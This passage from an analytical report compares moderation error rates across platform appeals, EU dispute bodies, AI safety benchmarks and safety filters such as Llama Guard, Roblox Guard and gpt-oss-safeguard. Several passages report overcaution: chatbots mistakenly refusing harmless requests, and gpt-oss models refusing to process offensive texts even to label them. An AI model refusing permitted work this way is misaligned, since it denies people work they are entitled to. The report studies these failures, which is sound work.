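| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

To earn an Excellent grade, a model can give at most 12 violating answers to the official test's 12,000 prompts. No system had managed this when version 1.0 appeared. A Poor grade carries no penalty, though a buyer may choose another model or the developer may delay a release. Ghosh and colleagues say a later version may replace the yes-or-no verdict with a scale, which would distinguish a careless answer from a dangerous one.

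### Appealing to the platform

In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes disputed Facebook's removal of a picture, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*. The picture complied with Meta's rules because both nipples were blurred.

EU law gives someone in this position several ways to object. The platform must first provide a "clear and specific" statement of reasons, as the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* explains. It must also tell the user about its own appeal procedure, independent dispute bodies and the courts, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. People who report a post can also use the dispute bodies if the platform decides to leave the post up.

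These rights have been harder to use on Facebook and Instagram than they should be. In October 2025 the European Commission raised concerns about how Meta handled reports and complaints. Meta offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, down from 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that they do not solve the problem of unjustified account bans.

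The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users contested through internal appeals. Most of these appeals probably concerned the platforms' own rules, because 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's terms rather than the law.

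The reversal rate depends heavily on the platform. In the second half of 2025, the largest services reversed 39% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed, as calculated by Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Some of the services were far from that average:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
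| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the nearest thing to a "self-graded error rate", but it is a poor measure of error. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions were good, that its appeal reviewers were strict, or that many complaints were frivolous. Some evidence supports the last explanation, as YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, over 90% of the total across all the services. However, YouTube also decides which complaints are unfounded. At the other extreme, a marketplace might restore a listing once the seller supplies a missing safety certificate, which could count as a reversal even though the original removal was correct.

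Meta's figures on restored content are also an imperfect measure of its mistakes. Meta restores posts that it removed by mistake, but it also restores posts when circumstances have changed, and it doesn't offer an appeal where it sees extreme safety concerns.

### Taking a dispute outside the platform

The Czech photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish organisation that reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and others. It found that the picture broke no rules and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision.

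It is one of eleven certified bodies that settle such disputes, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Their rulings are not binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

In the first half of 2025, the dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases, according to the European Commission. The Appeals Centre's figures for April 2025 to March 2026 show how much such a percentage depends on which cases are in it:

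| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Upheld the platform's decision after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| Overturned it after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| Ruled for the user by default | 7,378 |

The Appeals Centre can rule against a platform by default if the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days. Platforms lost 59% of the cases in which the Centre saw the content, and 88% of all cases, including defaults.

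Maynard's analysis found that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025. Maynard suggests that users may take only their strongest cases this far, or that platforms may be too generous to themselves in internal reviews. But default rulings, in which a platform loses because it didn't respond, however good its original decision was, probably explain much of the result. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, made 66% of its decisions on restricted content without the information it needed for a full review. Nearly all of those decisions favoured the user.

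The 59% is more informative, but nearly half of the cases behind it concerned hate speech that a platform had left up. The results vary by policy and by the type of decision:

| Policy area | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 58% of 33 | 80% of 45 |
| Violence and crime | 60% of 20 | 75% of 183 |
| Hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |
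| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 48% of 229 | 61% of 18 |
| All areas | 52% | 63% |

Some of these samples are tiny, but they show that platforms make mistakes in both directions. If the Appeals Centre had received fewer complaints about hate speech and more about nudity, its overall figure would probably have been lower, without any change in how well platforms moderated.

The appeals system works worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspensions, but by the end of March 2026 Appeals Centre Europe had seen the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. In the other cases, platforms often said they couldn't find the post that had led to the ban, or sent only the user's profile text. The user then usually wins by default but may still not get the account back. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every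 week.

Even a full ruling may have little effect. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in about 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Users got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases. Two of the five authors who report these figures work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, although the Meta results don't make it look successful.

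Sullivan and colleagues object to the fees, arguing that free complaints reward dispute bodies for quantity over quality. They write from an industry partnership whose members would benefit from fewer cases, but the incentive they describe is real. Three bodies announced or charged user fees, and all three dropped them. The EU's system grew partly out of a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside review made a simulated platform's decisions more accurate. In the experiment, rulings were binding and users paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. The EU's system has neither feature, so the experiment is weak evidence that the system will improve moderation.

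A fee for appeals would also deter people who had only one holiday photo removed. Those who still appealed would tend to be confident of winning, so the share of overturned decisions might rise even if platforms moderated no worse than before.

*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside researchers and published by the European Commission in November 2026, concludes that the system works but needs better cooperation. It examines five problem areas: fees, which decisions are eligible, how platforms share information, how they tell users about the option, and whether they carry out the rulings.

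### From one case to the rule

Restoring one photograph doesn't prevent similar mistakes. If a classifier can't recognise blurred nipples, other photographers will have pictures removed too, and most won't spend two months disputing the decision.

The Oversight Board can do more about this through its policy recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of these by the end of 2025, and says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them, a much weaker promise than implementing 80%. One recent change gives users more specific notices when Meta removes their content after a formal government report. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board is also reviewing for the first time how Meta disables accounts. The review could help with the suspension cases that the dispute bodies can't examine.

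Some moderation mistakes come from software bugs rather than the rules. A bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms in late 2025. A user who lost a post because of the bug would have received the same kind of notice as one who lost a post because of a badly written rule, but fixing the bug required engineering work rather than a new policy.

### Why the error rates differ

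Meta publishes one error rate that doesn't depend on who complains. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates its enforcement precision by having people relabel a sample of the content it acted against. Two people may check an item, and a third settles any disagreement. In the first half of 2026, Meta reported average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so around one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

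This looks much better than the 30% reversal rate for appeals, but the two figures are compatible. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly affected users who appeal, and b the share of correctly affected users who appeal. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, then

reversal rate = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 9% of the removals, or 900, are wrong. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and only 5% of the other users do, the platform will receive 180 appeals from the first group and 455 from the second. It would reverse 180 of the 635 appealed decisions, or 28%. The other 720 mistakes would remain because nobody contested them.

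The reversal rate would equal the error rate only if people penalised wrongly and people penalised correctly were equally likely to appeal. But people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone who earns a living from videos has more reason to appeal than someone who posted a joke, and people who know the rules can tell when a platform has misapplied them. Organised groups also affect who complains, and they helped make March 2026 the Appeals Centre's busiest month.

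The published figures therefore describe different sets of decisions, and different people judged them:

| Figure | Share of what | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% wrong | All content on Facebook and Instagram, third quarter of 2025 | Meta |
| About 8–9% wrong | Meta's enforcement actions, first half of 2026 | Meta |
| 30% reversed | Decisions that EU users appealed internally over two years | Platforms |
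| 39% reversed | Complaints to the largest services with disclosed outcomes, second half of 2025 | Platforms |
| 52% overturned | Closed out-of-court cases about three platforms, first half of 2025 | Dispute bodies |
| 59% overturned | Cases in which the Appeals Centre saw the content, April 2025 to March 2026 | Appeals Centre |

The same mistakes can look rare or common depending on the denominator. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta described its errors both as about one in ten removals and as fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content. Both statements are true, but the first is more relevant to a user whose content has just been removed.

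Precision doesn't count harmful posts that Meta left up, which made up most of the cases the Appeals Centre reviewed. It also depends on how Meta interprets its own rules, so re-labelling is better at finding careless mistakes than bad rules. For example, two reviewers wrongly rejected the Argentine protest poem, and a third person following the same guidance might well have agreed with them.

### Do the official reports agree?

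Platforms' own figures are useful only if they are consistent. Trujillo and colleagues compared the transparency reports of eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025 with the statements that the same platforms had sent to the EU database. Besides the large gaps in voluntary enforcement at YouTube and Snapchat, they found wide disagreement about how often platforms acted on users' notices of illegal content:

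| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | None | 388,095 |

X had the largest difference in quality between its transparency report and its database entries, which Trujillo and colleagues scored 4.67 and 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. X had described almost all of its entries as synthetic media that it dealt with on the day of posting and without automation, which the researchers considered implausible. They suspect that separate teams prepare the report and the entries.

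Facebook and Instagram were much more consistent on numbers, but not on automation. Their reports describe extensive automated moderation, yet the platforms marked no database entries as fully automated. This matters for appeals because users who want a human to review a decision need to know whether one already has.

Platforms must also report how well their automated systems perform. Some of the results need careful reading:

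| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube, user content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook's systems can miss nearly half of all violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%, because accuracy also counts every acceptable post they leave alone. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and a system removes 520 of them along with 22 acceptable posts. It has missed 480 violations but handled 99.95% of all posts correctly.

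Taken at face value, YouTube's recall figure would mean that its systems missed almost everything, so an unusual calculation seems more likely. Facebook's 96% precision is compatible with the 91% in Meta's global report because the first figure covers automated systems and the second covers most of Meta's enforcement in a later period.

### How a benchmark labels an answer

Suppose a test prompt asks for pornography and the chatbot writes a tame love scene instead. If AILuminate's evaluator wrongly marks the scene as a violation, the mistake adds about 0.008 percentage points to the model's violation rate. Nobody receives a notice or loses an account, and the mistake will probably not be corrected.

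MLCommons hired two companies to label a set of answers. Three people rated each answer, and the majority vote decided its label. MLCommons used these labels to fine-tune some of the models in the evaluator and gave others written instructions. A further step combines the models' results.

MLCommons can also adjust how strict each model is by using its uncertainty, which it measures as entropy:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

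Here, p_c is the probability that the model gives to each verdict, safe or unsafe. A model that is 99% sure has an entropy of 0.06, and one that is only 60% sure has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. Verdicts with low entropy are more likely to be correct. Moving the threshold changes the balance between missed violations and acceptable answers that the evaluator wrongly flags.

Ghosh and colleagues chose to miss as few violations as possible, because most current models rarely break the rules and an evaluator that overlooked those rare cases would be of little use. This choice leads to a high rate of false alarms. Evaluator error was the largest source of uncertainty they observed, and the resulting error band can span several grades.

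They argue that the effect on grades is much smaller because the reference system suffers from the same false alarms. This is true for models that perform like the reference system, but it works less well for others. Suppose the evaluator catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. These rates are invented, as are the models:

| Model | True violation rate | Measured rate | Correct grade | Grade received |
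|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system | 1.0% | 2.9% | Good | Good |
| Perfect model | 0% | 2.0% | Excellent | Good |
| Safer model | 0.2% | 2.2% | Very Good | Good |
| More dangerous model | 4.0% | 5.7% | Poor | Fair |

False alarms make every model's violation rate look closer to the reference system's. The safer model breaks rules one-fifth as often as the reference system, but its measured rate is three-quarters as high. The more dangerous model gets a better grade than it should. No model could earn an Excellent grade with this evaluator, because even one that never broke a rule would appear to break one 2% of the time.

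The human labels can also be wrong, and a majority vote among three people without clinical training can't fix an error that all three would make. For suicide and self-harm, MLCommons asked a Stanford psychiatry group to look for unacceptable answers that an ordinary annotator might miss. The group proposed judging answers by how strongly the prompt suggests suicidal thoughts.

### Who can correct a benchmark?

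Platforms discover their mistakes mainly because someone has a reason to complain. A user whose post was removed wants it back, and a user who reported a post that stayed up wants it removed. With a benchmark, a model's developer has a reason to dispute a false alarm, but nobody has a reason to point out a violation that the evaluator missed.

The developer would also find it hard to make its case, because MLCommons keeps the official prompts, the exact models in the evaluator and the way it combines their verdicts hidden. It has a good reason to do so, since a developer with a copy of the evaluator could use it as a safety filter, block whatever it flagged and get a perfect score with an imperfect model. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors. Platforms publish their rules and have problems with people evading them, so it is not obvious that a benchmark could safely be as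 open.

Outsiders had little formal say over the guidelines. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the standard had no public comment period, which they describe as common for global policies. They want clearer instructions for annotators, more human checks on each answer and a more transparent way to give feedback on unclear rules.

Benchmarks also change less often than rulebooks. AILuminate still had the same twelve categories in mid-2026, but Meta had rewritten its hate speech rules in the meantime. Stability helps buyers, who can compare this year's model with last year's only if the test stays the same. MLCommons could correct its labels and rerun the old models, but some may no longer be available.

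A benchmark needs a reliable estimate of how often its evaluator is wrong, broken down by category and type of model. Regularly re-labelling a random sample, as Meta does to measure precision, would provide this without revealing the prompts. A benchmark doesn't need an appeal for every answer, because one wrong label among 12,000 barely matters, unlike a wrong ban, which can cost somebody their income.

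### Bans and refusals by AI companies

AI companies also enforce rules on real users, and Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and from the campaign site No AI Lockout, which quotes Anthropic's data for the last period.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
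|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |

Anthropic overturned about 1,500 bans on appeal in the first of these periods (4.2% of appeals) and 1,700 in the last (3.3%). Those rates are far below the 30% for platforms, but most platform appeals probably concern posts, not whole accounts. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, so a low rate could reflect accurate bans or strict reviewers. It publishes no precision figure alongside the rate that would help distinguish the two.

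The number of bans then rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the number in the previous six months, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Part of the increase may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. In 2025 it described enforcement only of its usage policy, but the 2026 version also mentions its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. The new total may therefore include bans for opening an account in an unsupported country, which are little evidence of harmful use.

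Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that banned users can log in and fill out an appeal form. They can also still export their data. Anthropic files reports under EU law for the services that the law covers. The overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* describes acting against accounts and blocking web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited content, both of which are similar to what platforms already do.

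When Claude or ChatGPT declines a request, the user doesn't receive a statement of reasons that names the rule, and may not be able to tell whether the model or a separate filter made the decision. Some models give a partial answer instead of refusing, which can hide the restriction. The user can rephrase the request, send feedback or try another model, but has no appeal that somebody must decide.

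For one person, a mistaken refusal is usually a much smaller problem than losing an account. But the model will probably refuse many other people who make the same request, so the mistake is more like a bad rule than a single bad decision. Benchmarks of harmless requests can detect some of these errors, but they measure refusals of test prompts, so they can't show how many people with harmless requests a model has refused in actual use.

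EU law may not help users much when a chatbot refuses a request. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and that ChatGPT must meet the Act's strictest tier of obligations by January 2027. But the Act's appeal rights concern restrictions on users' content and accounts. A chatbot that refuses to write a poem has arguably restricted neither, so the user would have a less clear right to an explanation than someone whose Instagram post was blocked.

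## How categories become safety filters

To build a safety filter, developers turn the definitions in a harm taxonomy into instructions for annotators, collect labelled examples, and train a classifier to reproduce the labels.

### From a definition to a classifier

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built the AEGIS2.0 dataset at the chip maker NVIDIA to train safety filters. They took their first categories from the taxonomies of OpenAI's and Google's moderation services, Meta's filter Llama Guard, and the 2024 MLCommons benchmark. The overlapping categories became a core list of 12, including violence, threats, profanity, and suicide and self-harm. A benchmark's categories can therefore end up in a filter even if nobody trains the filter on the benchmark's prompts.

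Twelve annotators labelled conversations between a user and a chatbot, with at least three labels per conversation. Annotators could mark an ambiguous case "needs caution", and the company using the filter decides whether to block such cases. They could also choose "other" and describe the harm in their own words. The researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories, such as malware, fraud and manipulation.

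The "other" option matters because a filter learns from the labels available to annotators. Suppose an annotator sees a request for 50 fake hotel reviews. None of the 12 core categories clearly fits, so without "other" the annotator might well mark it as safe, and the filter would learn to allow similar requests.

The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. They labeled whole conversations, so a conversation containing a harmful request was labeled unsafe even when the chatbot had safely refused it. Three language models therefore classified the answers in the unsafe conversations, and each answer received the majority label.

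The finished dataset has 34,248 items, about half of them prompts without an answer. The researchers used it to fine-tune a small Llama model as a filter that labels each prompt and answer as safe or unsafe, so that a developer can block the unsafe ones. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues found that adding the nine finer categories to the filter's instructions improved even its safe-or-unsafe labels. They attribute the improvement to test items about phishing, malware and unauthorised advice, which the core list didn't cover.

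### What a fixed list does to a filter

A filter with a fixed list of categories may do well on the harms its developers had in mind and badly on a platform's actual rules. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 19 filters and policies from eight fields, including finance, law and social media. For social media, a software agent collected 97 policies from six platforms. GPT-4o then extracted the prohibitions, split up compound rules, merged duplicates and grouped the results into categories.

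| Platform | Policies | Risk categories | Rules | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 7 | 12 | 52 | 6,528 |
| X | 16 | 14 | 134 | 14,368 |
| Instagram | 26 | 23 | 137 | 17,064 |
| Discord | 21 | 21 | 91 | 11,432 |
| YouTube | 22 | 18 | 228 | 28,436 |
| Spotify | 5 | 16 | 53 | 6,584 |
| Total | 97 | 104 | 695 | 84,412 |

Language models with weak safety training then wrote posts that broke each rule. A model made a harmless counterpart to each post by editing it as little as possible while reversing its purpose, for example by turning a scam into a warning about the scam. About half of the items are therefore violations.

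Kang and colleagues scored the filters by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of violations the filter catches, FP is the number of acceptable items it flags, and FN is the number of violations it misses. The table shows some of the results, multiplied by 100. The last row gives the calculated result for a hypothetical filter that flags every post.

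| Filter | Instagram and X | Reddit and Discord | YouTube and Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 76.8 | 75.7 | 79.2 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 33.1 | 38.4 | 32.7 |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 16.6 | 20.7 |
| OpenAI's text moderation service | 11.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| MD-Judge 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
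| *Flag everything* | *66.7* | *66.7* | *66.7* |

The best filter scored more than 70 F1 points higher than the weakest in every group. Thirteen of the 19 filters scored lower in all three groups than a filter that flags everything would. F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving acceptable posts alone, so this doesn't make them worse than that filter, which would be useless. But it does show that an F1 of 60 on a balanced test is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the filters were too lenient. On average, 70% of what they flagged was a violation, but they caught only 48% of the violations.

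A well-made filter can still score low, because Kang and colleagues ran each filter with its default settings. Each one therefore applied its own categories to rules that its developers hadn't written. A filter for hate, violence and sexual content, for example, isn't designed to flag fake accounts. But the reason for a miss makes little difference to a platform that wants to enforce its own rulebook.

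The results for Instagram show how coverage changed across versions of Llama Guard:

| Instagram category | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and manipulated media | 0.045 | 0.427 | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| Intellectual property and brands | 0.024 | 0.595 | 0.705 | 0.651 |
| Identity misrepresentation | 0.045 | 0.203 | 0.370 | 0.442 |
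| Child sexual exploitation | 0.479 | 0.437 | 0.744 | 0.694 |
| Harassment of protected groups | 0.769 | 0.620 | 0.777 | 0.734 |
| Sexual solicitation | 0.774 | 0.691 | 0.673 | 0.605 |
| Average of all 23 categories | 0.294 | 0.485 | 0.575 | 0.605 |

The average doubled, mostly because later versions caught harms that the first had barely covered. But the score for sexual solicitation fell with every version, so a company that upgraded because of the average would have got a worse filter for that harm. Kang and colleagues warn that filters may be getting worse at catching familiar risks as developers add new ones. Meta could also have lowered the score by narrowing its definition of sexual content. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because Meta hasn't released the training data.

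Across all 19 filters, scores on Instagram average 0.64 for harassment of protected groups but only 0.24 for identity misrepresentation. (Kang and colleagues report somewhat higher averages, 0.715 and 0.273.) Platforms prohibit fake identities but AILuminate leaves them out, which may partly explain the low score. However, the average was only 0.33 for intellectual property, which AILuminate does include, so a category's presence in a taxonomy evidently doesn't guarantee that filters have learned it.

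All the test data are machine-generated, which limits what the scores can show. An item counts as a violation because a model was told to write one, and the model will sometimes have failed. Text alone also can't properly test some rules, such as Instagram's on coordinated interference. LLM Guard may have had a slight advantage because it runs on GPT-4o, the model that extracted the rules. These problems could easily explain a gap of a point or two between the leading filters, but not a 70-point gap.

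### Giving the filter a written policy

When a filter is trained on a fixed list of categories, changing the list means labelling new examples and retraining the filter. A filter trained on Meta's old hate speech rules would have kept flagging posts that Meta began allowing in January 2025. Different businesses also need different rules. *LPG* (2026) gives the examples of a recruitment chatbot that must prevent discrimination in hiring and a financial adviser that must include the disclaimers regulators require. Some newer filters therefore take the written policy as part of their input, which lets a company change the rules by editing the text.

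*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, a filter from the gaming platform Roblox that checks what users ask language models and what the models answer. Roblox's taxonomy has 25 categories. Some are familiar, such as child exploitation and terrorism. Others are specific to the platform's business or audience, including paid random items, requests for donations, romantic content, and directing users to other sites.

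The researchers gave a language model the policy text and had it write prompts that might elicit violations. Three other models answered the prompts, and further models labelled the answers. They then added three public datasets, which brought the total to 384,233 examples. The researchers kept each dataset's categories and definitions instead of merging them, so that the filter would learn to apply whatever list of categories appeared in its instructions.

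Roblox's policy experts labelled the 2,872 conversations in the test set, with at least two of three experts agreeing on each label. Roblox Guard achieved an F1 of 79.6 on this set, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. On an older OpenAI test with a few broad categories, Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4 and Roblox Guard scored 70.3.

Nandwana and colleagues present the filter as able to adapt to new taxonomies without retraining, but one of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they trained it without the machine-generated examples, using only the public datasets, its score on Roblox's test fell from 79.6 to 20.3. The filter seems to have learned Roblox's rules mostly from examples, much as a conventional filter would.

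OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard depends more heavily on the written policy. OpenAI trained both open-weight versions to reason about whatever policy a developer supplies and then label the content. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that developers can change rules in hours instead of weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for subtle harms, for platforms with too few labelled examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where speed matters less than quality and an explanation.

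OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger version scored 46.3%, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, and the model OpenAI uses internally scored 52.2%. A model can score low on this measure even if it is usually right about each policy. With ten policies, for example, a model that was right about each one 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 46% of the time.

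### Exceptions and conditions

Platform rules have many exceptions, such as Meta's permission to quote a slur in order to condemn it, and these are difficult to apply for a filter that reads policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 conversations in ten fields adapted from AILuminate's categories. It pairs each conversation with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first is a list of independent rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third expresses a similar structure in invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it has learned about safety elsewhere.

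The table shows how often each model identified exactly the right set of broken rules. In the last column, the filter judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already organised for it.

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
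| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| With invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The filter's result on the second policy rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it no longer had to work out which rules affected each other. It could apply most of the rules but couldn't reliably combine them. A company could therefore do much better by organising its policy and checking each rule separately, but it would have to run the filter about 29 times per conversation.

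With the second policy, exceptions caused most of the errors for most models. A typical mistake was to apply an exception because of one phrase and ignore other details that ruled it out. A filter that made this mistake with Meta's rules might allow a slur because the post contained the word "condemn", even if the user was condemning something else.

Language models wrote the conversations and policies in this test too. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, so some apparent failures may be labelling errors. Requiring an exact match is also a harsh standard, because a conversation breaks about six rules on average. A filter that only decides whether to block a conversation needs to find just one broken rule.

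Image filters also perform poorly on unfamiliar policies. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), one specialised filter scored 62.5 on policy types from its training and 39.5 on new ones. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested filters under five policies, and Llama Guard scored 100 under one and zero under three. A filter that applied the same list under every policy would produce roughly this pattern.

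### Common and rare violations

A single post can break several rules. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models can find every violation in a text and follow rules that change from one setting to another. The texts came from public datasets, and a language model merged some of the simpler ones to create posts with several violations. Three models labelled the texts, and human experts decided the cases where all three disagreed.

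The first task has 1,400 texts, of which 980 contain a violation and 793 contain more than one. Some of the 12 labels are much more common than others. For example, 575 texts contain an insult, but only 34 involve drug abuse. A model's overall score therefore depends on how the benchmark combines the labels.

Micro-F1 adds up the correct and incorrect decisions for all labels and calculates one F1 from the totals. Macro-F1 calculates a separate F1 for each label and takes the average. Suppose a filter checks for 100 insults and 10 cases of drug abuse:

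| Label | Caught (TP) | Wrongly flagged (FP) | Missed (FN) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 90 | 10 | 10 | 180 / 200 = 0.90 |
| Drug abuse | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 / 12 = 0.33 |
| Micro-F1, from the totals | 92 | 10 | 18 | 184 / 212 = 0.87 |
| Macro-F1, the average of the two labels | | | | (0.90 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.62 |

The filter misses eight of the ten drug cases, but its micro-F1 still looks good because insults dominate the totals.

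Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1 and 0.54 on macro-F1 in the real test. Other strong models had similar gaps, such as 0.83 and 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3.1. They rarely flagged harmless texts, so their main weakness was missing the less common harms. A platform that looked only at micro-F1 could easily overlook that weakness.

Neither measure reflects how serious a harm is, and neither do the equal weights in many safety benchmarks. Macro-F1 is also less stable, because a few decisions about 34 texts can noticeably change the drug abuse score. In Roblox's test set, an extreme case, 892 violations fall into 22 categories. Seven of these have five examples or fewer, and intellectual property has only one, so the F1 of 79.6 gives almost no information about performance on those seven categories.

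### When the rules permit an insult

The second task in GMP has 2,000 texts and four sets of rules, for comments on a news livestream, live chat at an esports event, shopping reviews, and a discussion forum for programmers. Anything the rules don't prohibit is allowed. The shopping rules prohibit all insults, while the esports rules prohibit insults about gender but allow ordinary trash talk. The same insult to another player's skill should therefore be flagged in a review but allowed in the chat.

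Models did especially poorly on the esports rules. GPT-4.1's flags were correct 72% of the time under the shopping rules but only 51% under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even when the policy permits them, because their safety training leads them to treat such words as harmful.

That explanation is plausible, but precision also falls when violations are rarer, so the drop is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The test set has more than 1,100 labels for the behaviour that the shopping rules prohibit and fewer than 500 for the behaviour that the esports rules prohibit. A model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 30% of permitted texts would have a precision of 73% if half of the texts were violations and 47% if a quarter were. The difference in frequency could therefore explain most or all of the drop. A better test would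 compare how often a model flags the same insults when the rules permit them and when they don't.

Dong and colleagues found clearer evidence of interference from safety training in models they had to exclude. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave no usable answer for 58% of the texts in the first task, and gpt-oss-20b gave none for 92%, mostly because they refused to process offensive material even to label it. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from these two models, and the larger version refused only 0.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test. The tests used different material, but further training for moderation seems to have removed most of the problem.

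Showing the models two worked examples raised the average F1 on the changing rules from 0.58 to 0.61. Extra reasoning had mixed effects. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse on the first task when it reasoned at length, and took an average of 70 seconds per text instead of 10. But in Zhang and colleagues' test, more reasoning helped GPT-5.5 considerably with the most complicated policies. Reasoning may be more useful for working out how rules interact than for matching a text to a list of labels.

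### Why fixed lists persist

Filters with fixed categories can still outperform those that read a policy. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, provide a recent example from the AI company Reflection. Their filter has 14 fixed categories and gives each text a score for every one, without reading a policy or writing anything. They compared it with other open models on their own test, setting each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items:

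| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught | Computing power per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 93.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, given the policy | 66.1% | 39.5% | 14.2 |
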